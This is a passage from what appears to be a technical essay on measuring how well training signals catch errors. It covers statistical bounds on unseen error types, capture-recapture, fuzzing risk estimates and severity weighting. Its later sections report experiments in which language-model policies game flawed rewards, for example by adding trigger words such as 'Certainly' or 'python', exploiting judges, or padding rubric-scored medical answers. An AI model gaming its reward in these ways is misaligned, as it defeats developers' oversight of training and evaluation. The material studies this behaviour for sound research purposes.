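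The bound applies to the population the evaluator sampled from. If 300 sampled outputs contain no file deletions, at most about 1% of the policy's outputs delete files. But if only a tenth of the policy's outputs are wrong, file deletions could still make up 10% of its errors. To bound their share of the errors at 1%, the evaluator would have to examine 300 wrong outputs and find no file deletions among them.

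The rule can also test a whole list. The evaluator fixes the list, draws 300 new failures and counts those that fit none of the types. If the count is zero, the missing types together account for less than about 1% of failures, at 95% confidence. The run of failures that led the evaluator to stop adding types can't serve as this sample. An evaluator who keeps reading until 300 failures in a row fit the list will eventually get such a run by luck, even if the list is incomplete.

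Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests that try to make a model produce harmful output, and credits the underlying bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. A clean result does little to distinguish between much lower harm rates. With 520 prompts, it is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Bounding an error's rate at one in 100,000 outputs would take about 300,000 draws without that error.

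The draws counted must be independent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-admission rate. Counting each component once under each set of conditions gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as only descriptive. That seems right, since testing one component under several conditions isn't the same as testing several components. The paper also states that the limit is no guarantee for kinds of component that weren't tested.

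Outputs for the same prompt have this problem too. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight outputs for one prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. If a particular error were equally correlated, n outputs in groups of m per prompt would be equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1) × 0.53) independent outputs. About 300 outputs in groups of eight would then be equivalent to only 64 independent ones, and the upper bound would be nearly 5% instead of 1%.

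*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) shows how concentrated failures can be. Across four models, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples, while several prompts produced a failure every time. One model failed on about 32% of its samples, yet roughly two thirds of its prompts looked safe. Three samples without a failure are weak evidence that a prompt is safe, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

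### Capture-recapture: comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many in a later catch have marks. The same calculation works for two people reviewing a fixed set of outputs. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 12 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 40 errors, or 30%. If she finds 30% of all errors, her own 30 imply a total of

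$$\frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Together the reviewers found 58 different errors, so the estimate is that 42 remain.

The calculation assumes that finding an error doesn't make one reviewer any more or less likely to match the other, that neither reports false errors, and that somebody can tell when two reports describe the same error. Real reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes. Suppose there really are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard. The first reviewer finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 40. The second finds 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 30. Even if they work separately, they should have about 18 errors in common, and the estimate will be

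$$\frac{40 \times 30}{18} \approx 67$$

They have found 52 different errors and would conclude that only 15 remain, when the true number is 48. Errors that neither reviewer can recognise make no difference to the estimate, however many there are. (If the reviewers divide the work, with one checking the arithmetic and the other the formatting, they will have few errors in common and the estimate will be too high.)

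Language models are cheap to use as the two reviewers, but their mistakes overlap heavily. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. On TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues found that the three best models agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Accurate judges would also agree, but none of these models was very accurate, so they must often have missed the same hacks.

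Repeated runs of the same model had an average kappa of 0.80. Using a different model for the second run apparently made the judgments almost no more independent. If two such judges each found 40 of 100 errors and had 36 in common, the capture-recapture estimate of the total would be about 44.

### Undiscovered bugs in software

Software testers have used estimates of this kind to decide when to stop fuzzing a program with generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and each behaviour of the program, such as the path it takes through the code, as a species. Good-Turing then estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour. If the fuzzer has found no bugs, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal one, because triggering a bug would be a new behaviour.

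The bound can be very loose when one input shows many behaviours. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program with a rarely used branch about 1,000 steps long. After 99 inputs, the fuzzer has reached four pieces of code exactly once. The hundredth input enters the long branch, and the number of pieces reached exactly once rises to 1,021. Dividing this by the 100 inputs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one of these pieces. There are three such inputs, so the estimate is 3%.

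In a 24-hour run on the program Freetype2, the fuzzer reached 425 pieces of code exactly once, and these fell into 59 clusters. When it then ran an equal number of further inputs, 58 of those inputs reached new code. The number of clusters was therefore an almost exact estimate of how many inputs would reach new code, while the usual Good-Turing count was about seven times too high.

The same correction matters when an output can have several types of error. In the earlier example, five types occurred once among 200 failures. If all five came from a single output, only one failure in 200 contained a type that no other failure had, and the better estimate is 0.5%.

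Lee and Böhme also tested both methods on four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find. Their own estimates were much closer to the actual chance of finding a bug than Good-Turing's, but were still too high by average factors of roughly 40 to 350, because most new code contains no bug. Testers relying on estimates that high would waste time but wouldn't stop too early.

Underestimates are more dangerous, and they arise when the fuzzer uses earlier results to choose later inputs. A greybox fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code and alters them to make more, so the chance of reaching a given bug can rise during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for fuzzers without this feedback substantially understate the risk. Even one method designed for greybox fuzzing gave estimates at least 100 times too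 low for every program in Lee and Böhme's experiments.

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because a type of error that was too rare to appear in the first sample could become common if the signal accepts it. The errors in Zhang's small models stayed much the same through training, so an early estimate might have stayed accurate there, but an evaluator can't assume this in advance.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose two ways to check estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can ever reach. The first is to generate artificial programs for which the right answer is known. The second is to group the same data differently, for example by hour instead of by quarter-hour, and see whether the estimate changes when it shouldn't. The paper is a study plan with no results yet, but an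 evaluator could try something similar by grouping failures first by prompt and then by batch of prompts.

### Rare behaviour in language models

A sample can also contain evidence about a behaviour that never occurs in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt will produce a given behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A model that refuses every time in a small test may still have some chance of complying, which can be measured from the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs.

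They extrapolate from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities to larger numbers of prompts. For each prompt with probability p, they calculate the score −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line relating this score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. For example, the line might imply that the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

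Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast risks among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast the single worst prompt over a range of sample sizes. Of those forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten worst, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

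This is far more informative than the rule of three, which would use only the fact that none of the 900 outputs was harmful. But it works only if the extreme prompts follow the same line as the merely bad ones and later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The evaluator also has to specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can't reveal a type of error that nobody has thought of.

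### Unseen errors in the detection rate

These estimates cover how often unseen errors occur, or how many there are in a fixed set of outputs, but not whether the signal would catch them. Suppose the signal catches 80% of the failures that fit the list, and Good-Turing estimates that 2.5% of failures belong to unseen types. If that estimate is right, the detection rate on all failures is 78% if the signal misses every unseen error and 80.5% if it catches them all. The missing types therefore make little difference to the detection rate when errors are weighted by frequency.

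Missing error types can greatly affect the average detection rate when each type counts equally. If the list has 20 types with an average detection rate of 80%, and another 20 types are missing, the true average could be from 40% to 90%. The range is this wide even if the missing types account for only 2.5% of the failures, as they easily could. Developers probably write more tests for the errors on their list than for errors they haven't imagined, so the lower part of the range is more plausible.

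The estimates don't limit how severe the unseen errors are, either. If each one is 100 times as severe as a listed error, the unseen 2.5% of failures make up 72% of the total weight. The detection rate weighted by severity could then be anywhere from 22% to 94%, and a larger sample of the listed types would not narrow that range.

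## Weighting errors by frequency in use and by severity

Some errors reach users every day and others once in ten years, and their severity ranges from a misplaced comma to deleted customer files. Software and safety engineers have long weighted failures by frequency and severity, and an evaluator can use their methods to choose the weights w(e) in the detection rate.

### The operational profile

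*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a method for directing effort to the parts of a program that people use most. An operational profile lists the tasks a system performs and the probability of each. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives the example of a call-forwarding product, adapted from an AT&T project. Fax calls made up 17% of its use, so they received 85 of the 500 test cases. The testers could then adjust how often each test ran to account for critical tasks.

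Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, show the benefit with a program that performs task A 90% of the time and task B 10% of the time. Each task has ten faults, and each fault takes an hour to find and fix. If the developers spend five hours on each task, five faults remain in each, and weighting them by use gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If they spend nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. (Spending all ten hours on A would reduce it to 1, so dividing the time in proportion to use isn't actually optimal here. In practice, the last faults in A would probably take longer to find than the first ones in B.)

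The frequency in use of an error in a policy's programs is the product of three probabilities. If 2% of users' requests are for a certain kind of program, the policy makes a certain error in 5% of those programs, and the error affects 1% of the inputs that users then give the program, the error causes one failure per 100,000 uses. An error that is just as common in the code but affects every input would have 100 times the weight.

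The first of these probabilities is hard to estimate for a general-purpose model. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), a profile would need frequencies for combinations of intent, language, expertise, document type and other circumstances. Records of past use help, but they may contain few requests of some important kinds, and users' feedback may be selective.

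A model's estimated reliability can depend heavily on the assumed mix of questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions, BoolQ, and 55.2% on another, RACE-H. A simple weighted average of the two scores is 87% if a tenth of users' questions resemble RACE-H and 59% if nine tenths do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well on both sets, so its reliability hardly depended on the mix. These mixes were illustrative and not taken from usage records. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes counting the requests in each group in a usage log and stating each group's share as a range, which narrows as the log grows.

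### Delivered reliability

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) argues that testing methods should be judged by how reliable the program is after the faults they find are fixed, rather than by how many faults they find, because developers test a program to make it fail less often in use. The paper compares debug testing, in which testers pick the inputs they think are most likely to expose a fault, with operational testing, in which they draw inputs at random from the operational profile.

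Let q_i be the probability that fault i causes a failure in a single use of the program, and t_i the probability that a single test exposes it. If the developers fix every exposed fault perfectly and no two faults affect the same input, the expected probability of failure after T tests is

$$\sum_i q_i (1 - t_i)^T$$

because a fault still causes failures only if all T tests missed it. In operational testing, t_i equals q_i, so the tests tend to find the faults that users would meet most often.

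Frankl and colleagues use a program with two faults to show that the testing method that finds more faults can result in the worse program. In a version with invented numbers, the common fault causes a failure in 1 use in 100, and the rare one in 1 use in 100,000. The debug testers have a good idea where the rare fault might be, so they run 50 of their 100 tests there, each with a 20% chance of exposing it. Each of their other 50 tests has a 1% chance of exposing the common fault. The operational testers draw all 100 tests from the operational profile.

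| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the rare fault | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance of finding the common fault | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| Expected number of faults found | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| Expected probability of failure afterwards | 0.61% | 0.37% |

Debug testing finds more than twice as many faults, but its program fails 65% more often.

Debug testing can also do better than operational testing. Testers who can guess where the common faults are will beat random sampling, and operational testing has almost no chance of finding faults that are extremely rare in use. Which method does better can also depend on how one measures reliability. In another example, Frankl and colleagues give a program one large fault, which causes a failure in 1% of uses, and five small ones, which each cause a failure in 0.1%. They allow six tests, and debug testing has an even chance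 of finding each small fault. Debug testing then leaves a lower expected probability of failure, 1.24% against 1.44%. But it has only a 4.1% chance of reducing the probability of failure to 1% or less, compared with 5.8% for operational testing, which has six chances to find the large fault instead of one.

A detection rate with equal weights has the same weakness as a count of faults. In the two-fault program, a signal that detects only the rare fault and one that detects only the common fault would both score 50%. If the faults were weighted by use, the signals would score 0.1% and 99.9%. The comparison between fixing faults and training is loose, because a fix removes a fault permanently, while a low reward only makes an output less likely.

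### Frequency in training and frequency in deployment

The on-policy samples described earlier weight errors by how often the policy makes them on the training prompts, but users may ask for different things. Suppose a developer trains a coding model mostly on contest problems, but its users mostly want scripts that tidy small spreadsheets. All the failures are programs that either run too slowly on large inputs or misread dates.

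| | Share of wrong outputs in training | Share of failures in use | Signal A catches | Signal B catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too slow | 70% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Misreads dates | 30% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| **Detection rate, weighted by training** | | | **75%** | **59%** |
| **Detection rate, weighted by use** | | | **45%** | **77%** |

Signal A has the higher detection rate if slow programs make up more than half of the errors, and B does if they make up less. The developer therefore needs only enough evidence to tell whether that share is above or below half, not a precise profile of use.

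The training weights estimate how much of the policy's wrong work the signal will reject in the next round, while the weights from use better reflect the failures that customers will meet. But a signal can discourage only errors that the policy makes during training. If none of the training prompts involved dates, B's 80% would not help, and the developer should add such prompts before choosing a signal.

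### Expected undetected harm

Frequency alone treats a daily nuisance as worse than a yearly disaster. Frankl and colleagues leave severity out of their model, though they note that the same analysis could apply to each level of severity separately. To combine the two, an evaluator can calculate the expected undetected harm:

$$H = \sum_{e \in E} f(e)\,c(e)\,\bigl(1 - d(e)\bigr)$$

Here f(e) is the number of times users would meet error e over a stated amount of use, c(e) is the average cost each time, and 1 − d(e) is the chance that the signal misses it. An error that would occur 20 times, costs $50 each time and has a 10% chance of being missed adds $100.

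If each weight w(e) in the detection rate D is f(e) × c(e), then H equals (1 − D) times the total weight. H and D therefore always rank two signals the same way on the same errors. H also gives the size of the undetected harm, which could be $100 or $10 million at a detection rate of 90%. The last column of the sorting example used weights of this kind, with a total of 650, of which the tests missed 447. If the signal were a filter that blocked every output it rejected, H would be the harm that reached users. In training, H is only the harm from errors that the policy makes now and the signal fails to penalise.

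Some evaluators estimate the number of failures without weighting them by severity. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the expected number of queries by the probability of failure, so a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean about 100 failures in ten million queries. It then repeats the calculation with wider definitions of failure. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, the next adds other answers in which the model failed to refuse, and the widest adds gibberish. Choosing a definition involves a judgement about severity, because it determines whether a gibberish answer counts as much as a harmful one or not at all.

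### Severity grades and risk priority numbers

The harm done by a bad translation is hard to measure in money. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for evaluating translations, has reviewers mark each error, name its type and grade its severity. A common set of weights is 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. If an error set has 80 minor errors, 18 major ones and 2 critical ones, the two critical errors carry 50 of the 220 points, or 23% of the weight, compared with 2% if all errors counted equally.

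Under these weights, one critical error counts as much as 25 minor ones. People can dispute that ratio, and the right one surely differs between a novel and the dosage instructions for a drug, but the weights at least make it explicit.

The risk priority number is harder to interpret. It comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and score each from 1 to 10 on severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The number is the product of the three scores, so its formula closely resembles the one for expected undetected harm.

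The standard objection is that the scores are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distances between grades. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no fixed meaning. Suppose one failure scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and another scores 4 on all three. Their products are 60 and 64, so the second ranks higher. Squaring every severity score would keep the severity grades in the same order but change the products to 600 and 256, reversing the ranking.

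A team can reasonably use the product of the scores to decide what to discuss first, and sensible teams also look at every failure with a high severity score, whatever its product. But that doesn't justify using the product to weight a detection rate that someone will use to choose between signals. An alternative is to give the scores a fixed meaning. If each step on every scale stood for a tenfold increase, the scores would be logarithms and should be added. The two failures would then score 15 and 12, which would make the first 1,000 times as harmful.

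Some engineers have stopped multiplying the scores. A 2019 handbook from American and German car industry bodies replaced the product with a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores. DSI's *FMECA Criticality Report*, the documentation for a reliability tool, warns that the criticality numbers in the American military standard MIL-STD-1629A cannot be compared across severity classes. The standard also includes a grid with severity on one axis and five levels of probability on the other, which keeps the two judgements separate. A grid can show that one signal is better than another in every cell, but it can't rank two signals that are each better in some cells.

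### Importance weights in a medical reward

Developers also put importance weights into the reward itself. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Another model checks each answer against the criteria, and in one version the reward is a weighted sum of its verdicts. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, combines its criteria similarly, but physicians wrote them. Who writes the rubric may matter, since *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites evidence of a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics.

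*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against such a sum, using Qwen3-4B and medical rubrics that physicians had not written. The trained model was scored on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each question, which resemble the training rubrics. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which cover, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model did the scoring, but it agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as the physicians agreed with one another (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65).

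When the reward is a sum of points, easy points elsewhere can offset a missing diagnosis. Before any training, the developers altered the model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points out of 100, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. If the error set consisted of answers without their key recommendation, this signal would detect almost none of them.

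As a remedy, the developers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, gave no weight to criteria about formatting or duplicates, and penalised needless tests. The policy still scored only 25.3 on the physicians' criteria. About 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all the criteria had started with equal weight, these changes would have raised the critical share of the available points only to about 38%, so a policy could still have earned most of the reward without meeting any critical criteria.

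Grouping the criteria worked better. The policy scored 36.8 when a group earned its points only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a stated failure. It scored about the same, 36.7, when the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score, so the all-or-nothing rule may not be essential. Both scores were far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because an answer could still make up for failing one group by passing another.

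*ResidencyRL* (2026) subtracts penalties for severe failures in simulated consultations from a weighted clinical score. The clinical score runs from 0 to 3 and the total from −3 to 3, so the combined penalties can cancel a perfect clinical score. Whether a single safety failure can do so depends on the size of its penalty.

### A rare catastrophe

With a weighted detection rate, too, catching many minor errors can make up for missing every severe one. Suppose that in a million uses, a coding model makes 10,000 routine errors that cost $10 each and one error that deletes a customer's database. Signal A catches 95% of the routine errors and never catches the deletion. Signal B catches 80% of the routine errors and has a 90% chance of catching the deletion.

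| Cost of the deletion | Its share of the total weight | Detection rate, signal A | Detection rate, signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 9% | 86.4% | 80.9% |
| $100,000 | 50% | 47.5% | 85.0% |
| $1,000,000 | 91% | 8.6% | 89.1% |

If a deletion costs $10,000, signal A has the higher rate, but you can't tell from its 86.4% that it misses every deletion. Raising the cost of a deletion to $100,000 puts B ahead by 37.5 points. At $1 million, the deletion has so much weight that the other 10,000 errors barely affect the average.

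The evaluator knows least about the dominant weight. If the deletion has occurred three times in three million uses, the best estimate of its rate is one per million, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per million, a fourteenfold range. The severity must also be estimated, and it might depend on whether the customer kept a backup.

Calculating the break-even cost of the deletion is more useful than arguing over a best estimate. Signal A saves $15,000 more than B on routine errors, and B saves 90% of the cost of the deletion, so they are equal when the deletion costs $15,000 ÷ 0.9, or about $16,700. If everyone agrees that losing the database would cost at least $50,000, B is the better signal at this frequency, and no better estimate is needed. At 0.2 deletions per million uses, the break-even cost rises to about $83,000, so a minimum of $50,000 would no longer be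 enough to decide which signal is better.

### A minimum for each severe class

The evaluator can instead require a minimum detection rate for every severe class of error and use the weighted average only to compare signals that pass. Signal A would then fail whatever weight deletions were given, because it never catches them. Musa and Williams suggest a mild rule of this kind for testing, which is to run every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and non-critical.

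Showing that a signal meets the minimum requires many severe errors. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of a class, it has to catch 59 independent examples without a miss. Showing that it catches at least 99% takes 299. A policy that deletes a database once in a million uses won't produce enough examples, so people have to plant them, and planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

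A good signal can also fail by chance. A signal whose true detection rate for a class is 99% has only a 55% chance of catching 59 out of 59 errors. If there are ten such classes, its chance of passing all ten tests is about 0.3%. Using larger samples and allowing a few misses would be fairer, but would require an even greater number of severe errors.

A developer can also meet a minimum in a useless way, by making the signal reject every program that touches a database. The evaluator should therefore measure the false rejection rate on correct programs that touch databases. An overall false rejection rate could hide the problem if such programs are uncommon.

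Then there is the question of where to set the minimum. Slides from a software quality course at RIT, the Rochester Institute of Technology, reproduce a table by Musa that gives a target failure rate for each level of harm:

| Impact of one failure | Target failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of deaths, or more than $1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| One or two deaths, or about $1 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
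| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100 | 1 in 100 |
| $10 | 1 in 10 |
| $1 | 1 |

Multiplying the cost by the target rate gives about $1 per hour in every row, so these limits amount to an expected-harm calculation with the same budget for each class. They also assign a dollar value to human life, which people often hope to avoid by setting limits instead of weights.

An evaluator can turn such a target into a minimum detection rate. If a model makes a $1,000 error 20 times in 1,000 hours of use and the target is once, a filter would have to catch 19 of the 20, or 95%. If the model made the error 200 times, the filter would have to catch 99.5%. A fixed minimum of 95% for every severe class does not account for how often each error occurs, so it can be stricter than necessary for a very rare error and far too lax for a common one. Adjusting the minimum requires an estimate of each severe error's frequency,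 which is one of the numbers that made the weighted average unreliable.

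## Weighting errors by their effect on training

An evaluator might weight each error by how much it damages the policy when the training signal misses it. Rewarding some wrong outputs ruins a policy, while rewarding others changes almost nothing. Weights based on an error's frequency in use and its severity don't reflect this difference, because they measure harm to users.

The direct way to find this weight is to train the policy twice, once with a signal that accepts the error and once with one that rejects it, and compare the results. For a set of 100 errors, that would take 101 training runs. Researchers have instead looked for properties of an error that predict its effect.

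In GRPO, rewarding an error moves the policy only when other outputs for the same prompt score lower. In the sorting example at the start, a wrong program that passed the tests got an advantage of +1.29 because five of the eight programs had failed. If all eight had passed, every advantage would have been zero, and the update would not have made the wrong program more likely.

### Random and systematic errors

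*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a study from ETH Zurich, planted errors in an otherwise exact signal and tracked their effect on training. The task was arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could check every answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used four answers to each of 64 new questions, and about 20% of the answers were right at the start of training.

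Some of the planted errors were random. For example, the signal might accept each wrong answer with a probability of 50%, whatever the answer looked like. Others were systematic, meaning they depended on a property of the answer, such as whether it contained a certain word. A policy can learn to produce a property that earns a reward, but it can't influence which wrong answers are accepted at random.

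The table shows the share of new questions that each model answered correctly after training.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts a random half of the wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of the correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
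| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

A delay means that the policy learns more slowly but ends up close to one trained with the exact signal. This only loosely fits OLMo's result when the signal rejected half of its correct answers, since OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

In a plateau, the policy stops improving too early. When the signal accepted approximate answers, nearly all of the policy's answers earned a reward by about step 50, which left almost no differences in score to learn from. The improvement before the plateau may also be smaller than it looks. Untrained Qwen scored 20.6% at the training temperature but 53.3% at a lower one, so part of the rise to 69.2% could come just from the model giving its most likely answers more often.

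The policy gets worse in a collapse. With "python" as the trigger, the models learned to write Python-like code and then make up its output, while with "Certainly" they mostly put the word in front of ordinary working. The same broad pattern appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

Systematic rejections of correct answers did much less damage. In an extreme case, the signal rejected every answer in English, so almost no correct answers earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. But a policy couldn't get around a signal that rejected every answer to one kind of question, so it would have nothing to learn from on those questions.

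Policies have found weaknesses similar to trigger words in real signals. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a judge that tended to accept outputs that opened like a chain of reasoning, in which 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. The other five did not collapse, so an error's effect on training depends partly on chance. Zhang's work with leaky test suites showed that a systematic error may not spread at all.

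### Conditional advantage

The signals for "Certainly" and "python" followed the same rule, yet one caused a plateau and the other a collapse. The researchers explain the difference by what else tends to appear in an answer that contains the word. They measure this with the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

S_t is the set of sampled outputs that contain the pattern, and A*(y) is the advantage that output y would get from an exact signal. C(t) is positive if outputs with the pattern do better than average and negative if they do worse.

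Suppose three of eight answers are correct, which gives an advantage of +1.29 to each correct answer and −0.77 to each wrong one. If a phrase appears in all three correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (3 × 1.29 − 0.77)/4, or about +0.78. If it appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, the result is about −0.26.

To test the idea, the researchers sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained model and looked for sequences of three tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then ran training about 60 times on OLMo, each time with a signal that accepted any answer containing one chosen sequence. These four results are typical:

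| Sequence | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Frequent patterns with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse. For example, rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering it. Frequent patterns with a positive conditional advantage caused a plateau, because the policy learned to use the rewarded phrase while still doing some of the arithmetic correctly. Less frequent patterns could still spread and cause a plateau if their conditional advantage was positive. If it was negative, they gradually disappeared and did little harm.

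Gupta and Joshi summarise the result by saying that the damage follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, but the damage doesn't rise or fall steadily with that product. From lowest to highest, the four products are about −0.017, −0.008, +0.011 and +0.033, and the corresponding final scores are 2%, 89%, 72% and 68%, so the pattern with the second-lowest product did the least damage.

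The evidence is also limited to short phrases in a single task. Eighteen of the runs hit a time limit before reaching the planned 300 steps because some collapsing models wrote very long answers. Still, an evaluator can measure both numbers before training and use them to distinguish errors that an ordinary detection rate would treat alike.

### A narrower error that did more damage

Suppose the right answer to a sum is 100 and the signal accepts anything from 90 to 110. The evaluator then narrows the signal to accept only 100 to 110, which halves the range of wrong answers it accepts. The narrower range lies entirely inside the wider one, so the new signal starts with a lower false acceptance rate. Both signals accept every correct answer.

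When the researchers halved the zone in this way, training went worse, especially for OLMo. The false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% with either zone. The researchers suggest that the one-sided zone pushed the policy to consistently overestimate the answer, or to underestimate it when they kept the lower half. The full zone rewarded slightly high and slightly low answers equally, so these pushes presumably cancelled out.

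The signal with the narrower zone detects every error the other one does, and more, so its detection rate is at least as high on any error set and with any nonnegative weights. Its Youden's J is also higher. Weighting by frequency, severity or error type could therefore never have ranked the other signal first, even though it was better for training.

Negative weights could account for this result, but they would mean that accepting certain wrong answers helps training. In this experiment, accepting answers that were too low helped only because the signal was already accepting answers that were too high. The effect of missing one error depends on which others the signal misses, so no fixed weight per error can describe it.

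The damage is also not proportional to how often the signal misses an error. When the signal accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, training was close to ideal. Under the formula, a 50% chance of detection would halve the error's weight, but here it removed nearly all of the damage.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

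Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use a simplified policy to work out which outputs gain probability during training. The policy answers a single prompt, and each possible output y has a logit, a number that determines its probability. Raising one output's logit while the others stay the same makes that output more likely. Each output also has a list of features, φ(y), and its logit is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a parameter that training adjusts. Writing ℓ_t(y) for the logit at time t, they show that

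$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\ell_t(y) = \pi_t(y)\,A_t(y)\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi_t(z)\,A_t(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

The left side is how fast the logit rises. On the right, π_t(y) is the output's current probability, and A_t(y) is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. (GRPO would also divide this by the standard deviation.) ‖φ(y)‖² is the sum of the squared features, which sets the scale. The sum after the plus sign is the effect of rewarding every other output z, where ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how similar z is to y. Rewarding z also raises y's logit if the two share features, and has no direct effect on it if they are unrelated.

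Suppose no two outputs share features and each output's feature vector has length 1. The best output has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, a mediocre output has a probability of 50% and a reward of 0.8, and the rest earn −1. The average reward is −0.08, so the mediocre output's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, while the best output's rises at 0.01 × 1.08, or about 0.011. The policy moves towards the mediocre output first, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay stuck there arbitrarily long if the best output starts with a low enough probability.

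If the signal wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the average falls to −0.98. The mediocre output's logit then starts to fall slightly, and the best output's logit rises at a rate of about 0.02. This error helps the policy reach the best output sooner.

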